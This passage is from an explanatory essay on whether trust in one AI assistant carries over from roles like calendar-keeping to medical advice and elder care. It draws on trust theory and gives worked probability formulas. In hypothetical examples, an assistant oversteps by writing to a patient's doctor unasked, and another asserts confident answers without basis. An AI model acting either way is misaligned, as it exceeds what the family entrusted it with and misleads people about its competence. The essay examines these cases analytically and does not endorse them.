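# Whether trust in an AI system carries over from one social role to another

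## What trust, a role and carry-over mean

A general-purpose assistant is one AI system that a company offers for many tasks and roles through a single interface. People use the same assistant to plan the week, ask about a rash, practise French verbs and talk when nobody else is awake. Different people used to do these jobs, and each had to earn trust separately. A single assistant raises the questions of whether trust earned in one role carries over to the next, and whether it should. These are partly questions for psychology and partly for the companies and families who decide what the assistant may do.

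Suppose a household AI assistant has kept a family's calendar for a year with few mistakes, such as double-booking a dentist appointment or putting a school concert on the wrong evening. Then an elderly mother moves in, and her son asks the assistant whether she can safely take two of her medicines together. Some weeks later, he asks it to keep her company and watch over her while everyone else is out. The software may not have changed, but the family now expects very different things of it, and most of their evidence about it comes from its year of keeping the calendar.

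### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research takes its definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable. One party accepts that another's conduct could hurt it because it expects the other to do something that matters, whether or not it can monitor them. Outside the workplace, trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something for an outcome that matters, when it could go wrong. That last condition excludes much that looks like trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a manager would punish any misconduct, and Mayer and colleagues count this as cooperation without trust. Similarly, a son who checks every calendar entry against his own diary uses the assistant but has hardly had to trust it.

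Trustworthiness is how far the trusted party deserves that dependence. It is a property of the assistant, whereas trust belongs to the son. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that people can trust what does not deserve it and fail to trust what does. For example, the assistant might be excellent on drug interactions, but the son might never think to ask it about them. Both trust and trustworthiness also concern something the trusted party is meant to do. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "trust them to do what?"

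Reliance is the observable act of depending on something, such as accepting an answer or delegating a task. In *Trust in automation*, a review that used research on trust between people to study trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with many other factors affecting whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because switching it on takes too long. The son may doubt the assistant and still follow its advice about the medicines because the pharmacy is shut.

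A drop in reliance from one role to the next is weak evidence that trust did not carry over, because reliance also depends on risk. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person weighs trust against the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts only when trust is greater. Suppose the son accepts what the assistant tells him about Thursday's appointments but refuses what it tells him about the tablets. He may trust it equally in both cases but see more risk in the second. Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that people confuse it with appropriate reliance.

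### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposed reasons for judging another party trustworthy to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Their example is a technical specialist whom colleagues trust with analysis but would not send to meet an important customer. Benevolence is good will towards the truster, beyond any profit for the trusted party, as when a mentor helps a junior colleague without having to. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since a person who pursues profit at any cost is also consistent.

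A person can give us some grounds for trust without others. A mentor with great skill and a spotless reputation may have no attachment to his junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to him. A kind mentor who does not understand the company may wreck the colleague's career while trying to help.

The year of calendar-keeping provides rather thin evidence on these grounds for trust. The family has learned a lot about the assistant's ability with dates but nothing about its ability with medicines. They have learned a little about its integrity, perhaps because it admitted double-booking the dentist or kept one family member's appointments from another who had no business seeing them. They have learned almost nothing about its benevolence, because keeping a calendar seldom sets the family's interests against anybody else's. Mayer and colleagues proposed a similar pattern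 between people, with integrity mattering most early in a relationship and benevolence mattering more later, once the parties have had dealings that could reveal it.

They also asked whether trust on one task raises trust on an unrelated task when the truster has no evidence of ability on the new one. They concluded that judgements of ability may not generalise across dissimilar tasks. They applied this caution only to ability, so under their model a good opinion of someone's integrity could carry over more than a good opinion of his skill. All of this is theory about people, and it concerns tasks within a workplace rather than changes of social role.

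Scholars dispute whether trust applies to machines. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. *Keep Trusting* cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics guidelines, for the view that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". Stamatiou and Karakonstantis (2024) reach a similar conclusion about voice assistants in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*. The objection is that trust involves more than reliance, which is predicting what a thing will do from what it has done. Someone who trusts a person also believes that he ought to do it and would feel betrayed if he did not, but a machine has no motives or commitments to betray.

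Manzini and colleagues accept part of this and answer the rest. They argue that people can trust an assistant in a derived sense, by trusting those who built and tested it. Many users also experience the relationship as one of trust while knowing that they are talking to software, and this exposes them to harm whether or not it counts as trust in the strict sense. Simply predicting what the assistant will do is not an obvious alternative to trusting it, since such systems are too opaque and too free in what they do to behave as regularly as a tool. These replies don't show that the assistant has good will, but they replace the question about its benevolence with one that can be answered, which is whose interests the system serves. Manzini and colleagues combine integrity and benevolence under the term alignment, meaning fit with the user's values and interests, and they ask for it from developers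 as well as from the product. They imagine a user who thinks of the assistant as a friend who books holidays, when its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Lee and See similarly match ability with what the automation does, integrity with how it works, and benevolence with the purpose for which its designers built it.

### How a role differs from a task

A task is a piece of work with its own standard of success, such as entering an appointment or checking the grammar of a letter. A social role is a position, such as adviser or carer, with expected duties, limits and stakes, and it usually covers many tasks. Lee and See quote two expectations from the sociologist Bernard Barber that show what a role adds. The first is that the other party will perform the role with technical competence. The second, a fiduciary expectation, is that he will put the interests of the person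 who depends on him above his own. A role can also produce trust before there is any record to judge. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because engineers in general are trained and regulated.

The same conduct can be right in one role and wrong in another. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a person who tells a chatbot that he is lonely, depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, declines to discuss his personal life and suggests that he look elsewhere for help. This might seem a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it looks like a fault in a mental health screener in a wellness app. Earp and colleagues sort the functions of relationships into care, transaction, hierarchy and mating, and ask whether the norms that people apply to one another "carry over" to AI systems in matching roles.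 Whether trust in an AI system carries over from one role to another is a separate question, but it depends on theirs, because the norms of the new role determine what the family would be trusting the assistant to do.

When the assistant moves from scheduler to carer, its duties, its limits, the stakes and the person at risk all change. A scheduler has done its job when the entry is correct, while a carer has to notice things that nobody asked about, such as a lunch left on the plate or speech that has begun to slur. A scheduler mostly does as the family tells it, but a carer must sometimes refuse a request or ring a doctor against the mother's wishes, and must know which decisions belong to a nurse. A missed dentist appointment can be put right with a phone call, whereas a fall that goes unnoticed all afternoon may be fatal. The son decides whether to trust the assistant, but his mother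 bears the result, and she may be in no state to check its work or complain about it. The model of Mayer and colleagues leaves her out because it includes only one truster and one trusted party. In that model, outcomes also feed back into the truster's judgement. Calendar errors come to light within days, but poor care can go on for a long time without the son hearing of it.

The question about the medicines falls somewhere between. On its face it is a single lookup task, but the family will act on the answer, which puts the assistant in the position of an adviser. Manzini and colleagues warn that someone who consults an AI system on a medical matter may come to believe that it is committed to their health, as a doctor is professionally obliged to be. Unlike a doctor, the assistant has no licence to lose if it neglects their health.

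Tasks within one role also differ in their stakes, and people adjust their trust accordingly. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 students use a single agent for errands such as email and scheduling, and found that the students set their trust task by task. A study of this kind can show that trust in one assistant varies between tasks, but not what happens to trust when the assistant becomes somebody's carer.

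### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how trustworthy a system actually is in a given task or role. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse, where people rely on automation beyond what it can do, and distrust to disuse, where they reject automation that would have helped them. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) applies both ideas to AI chatbots, along with a third failure that the early literature called abuse, in which designers deploy automation in ways that users cannot effectively monitor or manage. Selling the calendar assistant as a carer, without giving the son a way to see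 how the days went, would be an example of abuse.

Trust can be well calibrated for one function and badly wrong for another. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how finely a person's trust distinguishes the parts of a system. If the son's trust has little functional specificity, he judges the whole assistant by its work on the calendar, and he may then accept a confident but mistaken answer about the tablets. But if the assistant is good at spotting dangerous combinations and he ignores its warning because he sees it as a scheduling tool, his mother may take two drugs that are unsafe together. Manzini and colleagues add that distrust may be uneven across society, and they name older people among the groups that could lose out. How much the calendar record should count in the new role is a question about evidence, separate from how much the family actually lets it count.

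### Carry-over, spillover and disposition

Carry-over is a change in how much someone trusts a system in one task or role, caused by experience of the same system in another. The change can be a loss of trust. If the assistant ruined the Christmas schedule, the son might become unwilling to leave his mother with it, even if the fault had nothing to do with care.

Two other things resemble carry-over. One is spillover between systems, a change in trust in one system caused by experience of a different one. For example, the family might buy a separate care robot and trust it because the calendar software has worked. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* examines this kind of transfer between automated vehicles on the road and on the pavement, and *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* examines one way it may happen, through the maker's name. Spillover is not always easy to tell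 apart from carry-over. If the company replaces the underlying model but keeps the name and the voice, the family will feel that it is dealing with the same assistant, though an engineer might consider it a different system.

The other look-alike is a general readiness to trust, which varies between people and needs no experience of any particular system. Mayer and colleagues treat this propensity as a stable trait that sets how much a person trusts another party before knowing anything about them. For trust in machines, the usual scheme is Hoff and Bashir's. As *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises it, dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust, situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state in it, and learned trust comes from past or present dealings with a system. Learned trust is "initial" before a person has interacted with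 the system and "dynamic" once they have started to. In these terms, carry-over happens when the dynamic trust that the family built up over the calendar becomes part of its initial trust in the carer.

Disposition alone can account for a lot of a person's trust in an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated the AI's accuracy before seeing any results. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation went with an estimate 8.43 points higher out of 100, whatever the type of task. *Remotely seeing is believing* notes that long experience can change this disposition. A good year with the calendar might make the son more trusting of machines in general, and he would then trust both the carer and the car's autopilot more.

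### How a study can tell them apart

Imagine a survey in which a thousand families rate their trust in the assistant as a scheduler and again as a carer, and the two ratings rise and fall together. It would be natural to conclude that trust carries over. But suppose that each rating is the sum of a general disposition *d* and an opinion specific to the role:

scheduler rating = *d* + *s*

carer rating = *d* + *c*

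Suppose the specific opinions *s* and *c* are independent of each other and of *d*. The covariance of the two ratings then equals the variance of *d*, which is above zero whenever some people are more trusting than others. If disposition makes up half the variance in each rating, the correlation between them is 0.5, even though no trust has carried over between roles. Adjusting for disposition with a questionnaire helps, though a short questionnaire measures the trait imperfectly. The adjustment also cannot show which role the trust carried over from, since a family that has grown fond of the assistant as company may start to forgive its calendar mistakes.

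An experiment avoids this problem by randomly varying how well the assistant performs its first role. Half the families receive an assistant that keeps the calendar well, and half receive one that makes frequent errors. Nobody sees it act as a carer. All the families then read the same description of the caring role and rate how far they would trust the assistant in it. The carry-over is the average carer rating in the first group minus the average in the second. Random assignment spreads trusting and wary people over both groups, so disposition cancels out on average, and a difference larger than chance would produce must come from how well the assistant kept the calendar.

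The two kinds of evidence can disagree within one study. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Users who saw the assistant as more versatile tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent tended to trust it more. Yet displaying the extra functions did not reliably raise trust in the assistant's ability, integrity or benevolence. The experiment varied what the assistant displayed, not how it had performed in an earlier role, so it is relevant here for its method. Measuring the three kinds of trust separately is also worth copying, because a single score could hide the difference if a family, after a year of using the assistant for their calendar, thought it more honest but no more skilled in care.

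To separate carry-over from a general change in attitude toward machines, an experiment must also randomize whether the carer is the assistant that kept the calendar or an unfamiliar one. If good calendar-keeping raises trust in the familiar carer by eight points and in the unfamiliar one by six, only two of the eight points depend on its being the same system.

Even this design changes the task along with the role, and most experiments on trust in machines change only the task. To isolate the role, a researcher would have to keep the task the same. For example, an assistant could send the same reminder to take a tablet at eight each morning, in one condition as a scheduler for a healthy adult who set it up, and in the other as a carer for a woman who forgets. The roles would differ in what the assistant ought to do if the tablet is still in the box at nine.

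## When it is reasonable to carry trust from one role to another

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes three-place trust, in which A trusts B to do X. For example, someone might trust a neighbour to water the plants during a holiday but not to look after a daughter. In two-place trust, A trusts B with no particular task in mind. Philosophers agree that people trust in both ways but disagree about which is basic. If three-place trust is basic, a family that trusts its assistant to keep the calendar has so far trusted it with nothing else, and needs separate grounds for trusting it as a carer. If two-place trust is basic, trust belongs to the relationship between the family and the assistant, and continues when the assistant takes on a new role.

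### Trusting someone to do something

Most philosophers who write on trust treat the three-place form as basic, and Israel (2025), in *Navigating Vagueness*, counts Annette Baier, Russell Hardin and Katherine Hawley among them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier takes trust to be reliance on another person's good will. We cannot look after everything we value alone, so we let other people get close enough to harm it, and we can ask what we have entrusted to them. She therefore writes trust as "A trusts B with valued thing C".

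Good will does not determine what someone has been trusted with. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because he has taken charge of more than the parents left to him. A scheduling assistant would overstep in the same way if it noticed three missed appointments and wrote to the mother's doctor about her memory, because the family had trusted it with their diary and not with her health.

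Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than good will. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her account, we trust people to do something when we think they have committed themselves to it and we rely on them to follow through. Suppose a colleague always misjudges quantities and brings too much lunch, and someone else gets used to eating her leftovers. If she eats it all one day, he goes hungry, but she owes him no apology because her excellent record never amounted to a promise. By the same reasoning, a year of accurate appointments does not commit the company behind the assistant to watching over an elderly woman. Her son could rely on the assistant to do it, but he would have no claim to feel betrayed unless the company had taken the job on. Hawley derives two-place trust from three-place trust, as reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. General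 trust in the company would then cover only what it has committed to do.

### Trusting someone

Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that trusting a person is more basic than trusting them to do a particular thing. If one person trusts another, there must be something she would trust him to do, but trusting him to do one thing does not imply trusting him in general. Much of what people call trust also involves no particular task. A teenager leaves a diary on the desk because she trusts her parents, and it doesn't occur to her that they might read it. If she had to trust them specifically not to read it, something would already have gone wrong. An infant trusts his mother without any idea of what she has committed herself to. Faulkner thinks that simply being trusting, with no particular person in mind, is more basic still, and this is close to what psychologists measure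 as disposition.

Faulkner also argues that trustworthiness means doing what is appropriate, whatever that turns out to be, and that only two-place trust leaves room for this. Suppose a man asks a friend for her car keys, and she refuses because she can see that the plan he is set on will do nobody any good. She failed to do what he trusted her to do, but refusing was the trustworthy thing to do. A mother who asks her carer for a third sleeping tablet is in much the same position as the man.

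Domenicucci and Holton compare trust to love and friendship. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they remark that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for some particular thing, and they suggest that trust may be similar. The encyclopedia replies that trust may differ from love, and that the comparison loses its force if Hawley's derivation of general trust from commitments works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Karen Jones made a related objection in 2004, that three-place accounts, in which one person trusts another to do a particular thing, miss a "basal trust" that terror often undermines.

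Faulkner's case partly depends on treating three-place trust as a mixture of an attitude and an act of relying. That seems too narrow, because the son may trust the assistant to book trains and never travel by train. But if, as Faulkner observes, trusting someone to do one thing does not imply trusting her in general, then a year of trusting the assistant to keep the calendar does not show that the family has the kind of trust that would extend to its other roles. The family may have that trust, perhaps because the assistant has become a familiar voice in the kitchen, but then familiarity would explain the trust better than the assistant's record with the calendar does.

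The two-place view is most convincing as a description of the mother. If her memory is failing, she may come to trust the voice that greets her every morning much as a child trusts a parent, without asking what it can do. But her son, who is deciding on her behalf, has to ask, because her trust is not evidence that the system will detect a fall.

### Trust in a domain and trust in a relationship

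D'Cruz takes a position between these two in *Trust and Distrust* (2020), proposing that people trust one another within a domain of interaction, which is wider than a single task but does not cover everything. *Trust within Limits* (2018) defends the same idea on the ground that trusting wisely means making fine distinctions. D'Cruz also disputes Faulkner's claim that losing general trust leaves only distrust. He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, since he has no evidence about them either way. The family may likewise neither trust nor distrust the assistant as a carer. Not yet trusting it with the mother does not imply that it is untrustworthy, and the family can still learn whether it is a good carer.

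Israel thinks trust belongs to a relationship rather than to a task or even a domain. In his main example, a parent leaves a three-year-old with a close friend, Mel, along with exact instructions for the child's medicine. A shortage then leaves Mel with half the amount she needs, and she can't reach the parent or the doctor. She cannot follow the instructions, but she would break the parent's trust if she shrugged and gave the child nothing. By contrast, a friend who goes to buy concert tickets and finds them sold out has failed at the task without betraying anyone. Israel explains the difference by the rules that make up each relationship. On his account, to trust people is to rely on them to follow those rules, which still apply when the instructions run out.

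This account comes closer than the others to describing what changes when an assistant moves between social roles. In one of Faulkner's contrasts, between delivering mail and mending cars, both the task and the job differ, whereas a paid nurse could have done the same task as Mel under different rules. But the account depends on a relationship with rules that both sides know, and those may not exist yet for AI. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes relationships between people and AI systems as existing in a "normative vacuum". Its participants were unsure whether loyalty and exclusivity could apply to a nonhuman partner, and one was confused when her AI companion broke her expectations of commitment during a role-played date. The uncertainty was especially marked in these romantic relationships, but a family that asks a calendar assistant to sit with a grandmother might be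 just as unsure what it has the right to expect.

### How much a good record should count

Even if each role needs its own grounds for trust, those grounds can include evidence from other roles. Someone who holds the three-place view can still think that a careful bookkeeper is more likely than a careless one to be a careful treasurer. How much more likely depends on how strongly performance in the two jobs is correlated, which can be worked out.

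Let A be the percentage of occasions on which the assistant does its job properly as a scheduler, and B the same percentage for its work as a carer. At first the family knows neither, only how assistants of this sort tend to vary. Assume that A and B are jointly normal across those assistants. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average B among assistants with a given A lies on a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of A and B divided by the variance of A, which equals *r* × (spread of B / spread of A), where *r* is the correlation between them and spread means standard deviation. So for any one assistant

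B = average B + *r* × (spread of B / spread of A) × (A − average A) + remainder

and the remainder averages zero whatever A is.

A year with the calendar does not reveal A exactly, but it changes the family's estimate of A. Assume also that the year provides evidence about A only, so that it leaves the family's expectation of the remainder at zero. Taking the expected value of B before and after the year, and subtracting one from the other, gives

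new estimate for B = old estimate for B + *r* × (spread of B / spread of A) × (change in estimate for A)

Suppose the family starts with both estimates at 60, the spreads are equal, and a good year raises the estimate for A to 90. If *r* is 0.3, the estimate for B rises to 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 69. If *r* is 0.8, it rises to 84. If assistants vary only half as much in care as in scheduling, the estimate for B rises only half as far, so the second figure drops to 72. With equal spreads, a bad year that lowers the estimate for A from 60 to 30 would lower the estimate for B to 51 with the lower correlation and to 36 with the higher one.

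The estimate for B stays at 60 only if *r* is zero (leaving aside the case where assistants don't vary in care at all). Ignoring the calendar altogether is therefore a mistake unless the two roles are unrelated, and a researcher who scores any carry-over as an error has to assume they are unrelated. The family can't learn *r* from its own calendar, because *r* describes many AI systems and measuring it requires testing the same systems in several roles.

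The family can also raise its estimate of B and still be very uncertain about it. Even if the family came to know A exactly, the spread of its beliefs about B would shrink only to √(1 − *r*²) times its original size, which is about 95 per cent when *r* is 0.3 and 60 per cent when *r* is 0.8. If the correlation is weak, knowing exactly how well the system manages the calendar leaves the family almost as uncertain about care as before.

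Both assumptions could fail in this household. If the assistant had noticed during the year that the mother kept cancelling her physiotherapy, and had asked whether something was wrong, the family would have some direct evidence about care, which the formula leaves out. Joint normality also implies that the link between the two roles is equally strong among good and bad assistants. But if both jobs require understanding ordinary speech, an assistant that muddles every calendar request will be hopeless with the mother, while one that handles them all perfectly might still be a good or a bad carer. A bad record should then change the family's estimate more than a good one.

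### When an estimate is good enough to act on

Suppose relying on the assistant brings a gain if it succeeds and a loss if it fails, both measured against not relying on it. With *p* as the chance of success, reliance pays on average when *p* × gain is greater than (1 − *p*) × loss. Rearranged, that is

*p* > loss / (loss + gain)

A wrong calendar entry might cause about as much trouble as a right one saves, so the threshold is 0.5. If a failure in care does 19 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. The more generous of the two estimates for B is 84, which can be read as a 0.84 chance of success. A scheduler with that chance is well worth using. A carer with the same chance would leave the family worse off each time, by an average of 2.2 times the gain from a success. Even the 90 that the assistant earned on the calendar would be too low for care. The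 same estimate can therefore justify relying on the assistant in one role and not in the other.

The threshold depends heavily on what would happen without the assistant. If a trained carer would otherwise be in the next room, using the assistant saves some money but puts the mother's life at risk. If she would otherwise spend the afternoon alone, a fall the assistant misses may leave her no worse off, unless her family had stopped ringing because the assistant was there. Precautions also affect the threshold. An alarm pendant that reduced the harm of a failure from 19 times the gain to three times would lower the threshold to 0.75, and an estimate of 0.84 would then be enough.

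Some philosophers would say that too many precautions end trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way. But it also suggests that a parent can buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car and still trust him. An alarm pendant looks more like insurance. The threshold also leaves out another reason people trust each other. A parent may give a teenager an important task in the hope that being trusted will make him more trustworthy, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. There is no obvious reason to expect an assistant to become more careful because a family trusts it.

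### What people expect of each role

What counts as success also changes with the role. The Relational Norms model, which Earp and colleagues extend from relationships between people to relationships with AI, sorts what people expect of a relationship by four functions it can serve. Care means helping someone in need without expecting a particular return. In transaction, each side keeps track of what it gives and gets. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, ideally to the benefit of both, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. In a given relationship, people expect some of these functions and object to others, with varying strength. A parent who fails to feed a hungry child has done something terrible, while a restaurant owner who does not feed someone who cannot pay may attract little blame.

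In a sample from the United States, Earp and colleagues found that these norms predicted people's moral judgements of behaviour in different relationships better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. Those relationships were all between people, and the model describes what people expect of a carer or a boss, not whether they are right to expect it.

In these terms, a scheduler works under a norm of transaction with the family firmly in charge, whereas a carer works under a strong norm of care and may sometimes have authority over the person it looks after. Earp and colleagues ask whether an AI carer should be able to lock a door to stop an elderly patient from injuring herself. They suggest that people who are still competent to decide could agree to this in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A year of managing the calendar may have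 shown that the assistant does what the family tells it. That obedience made it a good scheduler but could be a poor sign in a carer, so for this one quality *r* might even be negative.

Earp and colleagues also describe how competence can turn into authority without anyone deciding that it should. They note that an AI may be incapable of real authority if authority requires moral responsibility. Still, people who see a system do well in one domain may begin to defer to it. For example, the mother might take a tablet because the assistant told her to, trusting its advice because it has never been wrong about the dentist.

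Most of these relationships also involve a third party, the company that provides the AI. Earp and colleagues compare it with a family that hires a nanny. The nanny has a transactional relationship with the parents and a caring one with the child. If the parents can no longer afford her, good parents will prepare the child for her departure, and the nanny may have grown fond of the child herself. An AI provider's role doesn't inherently involve such concern. The provider can alter the system, charge more for it or switch it off, and its interest in keeping people engaged may conflict with their interests. When an update to the companion app Replika stopped it from returning sexual advances, some users were distressed. In the model's terms, the company had removed the mating norm and kept the care norm. A family's experience with an AI before such a change may not show how the current system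 will behave.

One AI can also hold several roles at once, such as appointment manager, companion and fitness coach. Earp and colleagues see advantages in this coordinated support, but they warn that it gathers a great deal of private information in one place and leaves people unsure which norms apply. They suggest giving a system one main role and limited secondary ones, such as a tutor that can comfort a discouraged pupil without becoming a friend. Users may not keep to these limits. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Some used Replika, which is sold as a companion, for help with writing, and some confided in ChatGPT. This shows that people use one system in different roles, but not whether trust in one role led them to try another.

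### Whether good will and integrity should carry further than ability

Baier, in her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, describes trust as including a belief in the other party's good will and competence. That belief makes us willing to give them discretion, and a carer needs a lot of it. The two parts of the belief may not carry over equally well to a new role. D'Cruz argues that someone can distrust a person to do the wiring and still trust him with the plumbing, whereas a person who is indifferent to what happens to us will be dangerous in many domains. In the formula, *r* should be higher for good will and integrity than for ability, because jobs require different skills but a dishonest person can lie in any of them.

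A year of keeping the family's calendar well gives them little reason to be confident about the assistant's character as a carer. Suppose the year raises their estimate of its ability from 60 to 90, but their estimate of its integrity only from 60 to 65, because keeping a calendar rarely tests integrity. If the correlation between the roles is 0.3 for ability, the estimate of its ability as a carer rises to 69. Even if the correlation is 0.9 for integrity, the estimate of its integrity as a carer rises only to 64.5. D'Cruz mentions discovering that someone with a solid record had no feasible option except to be reliable. The record then stops being a reason for trust, although it gives no reason for distrust either. The same applies to most records of calendar-keeping, because the assistant had no feasible way to be unreliable.

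Good will is harder to define in an AI. Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that machinery can only be relied on, but that agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted, and she counts firms among the things that have wills. Even so, *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that companies design companions to invite norms of commitment and vulnerability, though the companions do not meet the conditions for those norms. A sympathetic reply from a companion, for instance, does not come from a functionally independent source, so the good will left to consider is that of the company that makes the companion.

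Baier says a customer can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poison off the shelves, and can also trust him not to want his customers harmed, at least while this doesn't reduce his profits. This fits the company well, but whether good will conflicts with profit can depend on the role its product plays. A company that sells a calendar by subscription does well when the calendar is accurate and the family spends two minutes a day on it. If the same company earns more when a lonely woman talks to its product for six hours, its interests may conflict with hers, even though the firm and the software are the same. So the argument that good will should carry over is plausible for a person but weaker for a company whose incentives differ between roles.

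Integrity has a more definite meaning for an AI, because people can observe whether a system admits mistakes, keeps confidences and stays within its limits. But the same principle may require different conduct in a new role. An assistant that kept the mother's appointments private from her son behaved well as a scheduler. If she asked it not to tell him about her fall, one of them might feel betrayed whatever it did.

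The part of integrity that most reasonably carries over between roles is knowing one's own limits, which is closely tied to ability. D'Cruz imagines a nephew, newly qualified as a lawyer, who offers to take on a difficult case. If lawyers have a professional duty to know what they cannot handle, the offer gives his uncle a reason to distrust him as well as to doubt his experience, though the uncle may see only the inexperience. That reason for distrust applies beyond this case. The same reasoning applies when the son asks the assistant about his mother's two medicines. If it gives a confident answer that turns out to have no basis, he learns that it will claim competence it lacks, which matters as much for an afternoon of care as for the tablets. If it tells him to ask a pharmacist, he learns nothing about its ability with medicines, but he has a little more reason to think that it would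 call for help when his mother needed it.

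## Studies of trust between people at work

People often change roles at work, as when an engineer becomes a team leader or a colleague becomes the boss, and their coworkers have to decide how much their record in the old role should count. But psychologists who study trust at work have mostly kept the role fixed, and economists who follow people into new roles usually measure their performance rather than how much others trust them.

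Mayer and colleagues expected trust in a person's ability to be specific to a domain. They also argued that a change of circumstances can alter trust in someone who has not changed. A junior employee who believes his mentor can advance his career may think less of the mentor's ability after top management adopts a new philosophy, even though the mentor is as skilled as before. A middle manager who reverses an earlier decision may look unprincipled until her staff learn that the order came from above. So if people trust a colleague less after her promotion, they may be reacting to the different pressures and allies of her new position, while their opinion of her old work stays the same.

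### Competence and care among managers

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, distinguished cognitive trust, which is based on judgements of a colleague's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which is based on care and emotional connection. He asked students and alumni of an executive MBA programme in southern California to list people from other departments with whom they worked well and less well, and to bring one from each list into the study. The final sample of 194 managers and professionals provided data on 175 pairs. One member of each pair rated the other on 11 statements, from 1 to 7. For example, raters judged whether the colleague's track record left any reason to doubt his competence (cognitive trust) and whether both would feel a loss if either moved to another post (affective trust).

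The two scores correlated at 0.63, so they shared about 40 per cent of their variance. But they were linked differently to other things McAllister measured. Cognitive trust tended to be higher when a superior rated the colleague's work highly (a correlation of 0.40), while the link with affective trust was weaker (0.18). How often the pair dealt with each other was more closely linked to affective trust (0.39) than to cognitive trust (0.19). Colleagues who reported taking a personal interest in the manager and listening to his worries also received more affective trust (0.39), but only slightly more cognitive trust (0.13).

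McAllister's explanation is that people learn about a colleague's motives from what she does beyond her job. Delivering a report on time may only be what she is paid for, but if she gives up her evening to help someone else finish his, he has some reason to think she cares about him. This suggests that affective trust might carry over to a new role more easily than cognitive trust, because it wasn't based on how well she did the old one. McAllister also drew on research into close relationships to argue that affective trust can outlast the evidence that first supported it. Once people have decided that a colleague cares about them, they may stop questioning it and explain away her lapses. They might then keep trusting her in a job she does badly.

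His survey could not test this, because he questioned people only once and nobody changed roles. He also assumed that cognitive trust leads to affective trust and did not test the reverse. He did not compare friends with other colleagues. His measure of how often a pair interacted combined three questions about work with one about informal or social contact, so it cannot show what friendship adds.

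Researchers also dispute whether his questionnaire measures two kinds of trust at all. A later review and meta-analysis by Legood and colleagues (2023) concluded that researchers should use neither his definitions nor his scales because they do not separate the two bases adequately, according to Psych Safety's entry on *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. Some of the questionnaire's statements have a clear problem. For example, the statement that the pair can freely share their ideas, feelings and hopes describes how close they are as much as why one would depend on the other.

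Still, the distinction between cognitive and affective trust seems to matter for what people are willing to do. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (2024) compared people's intention to rely on a colleague with their intention to disclose things to one. High cognitive trust could mostly make up for a lack of affective trust when it came to relying on a colleague, but not when it came to disclosure. Colleagues might therefore trust an accountant with an excellent record to handle a big client without wanting to tell her about their personal problems. People can both rely on and confide in someone within one role, so this is not direct evidence about a change of role. But it is a reason to expect that a record of competence will carry over better to a role in which people mainly need work done than to one in which they need somebody to talk to.

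### What a single act reveals

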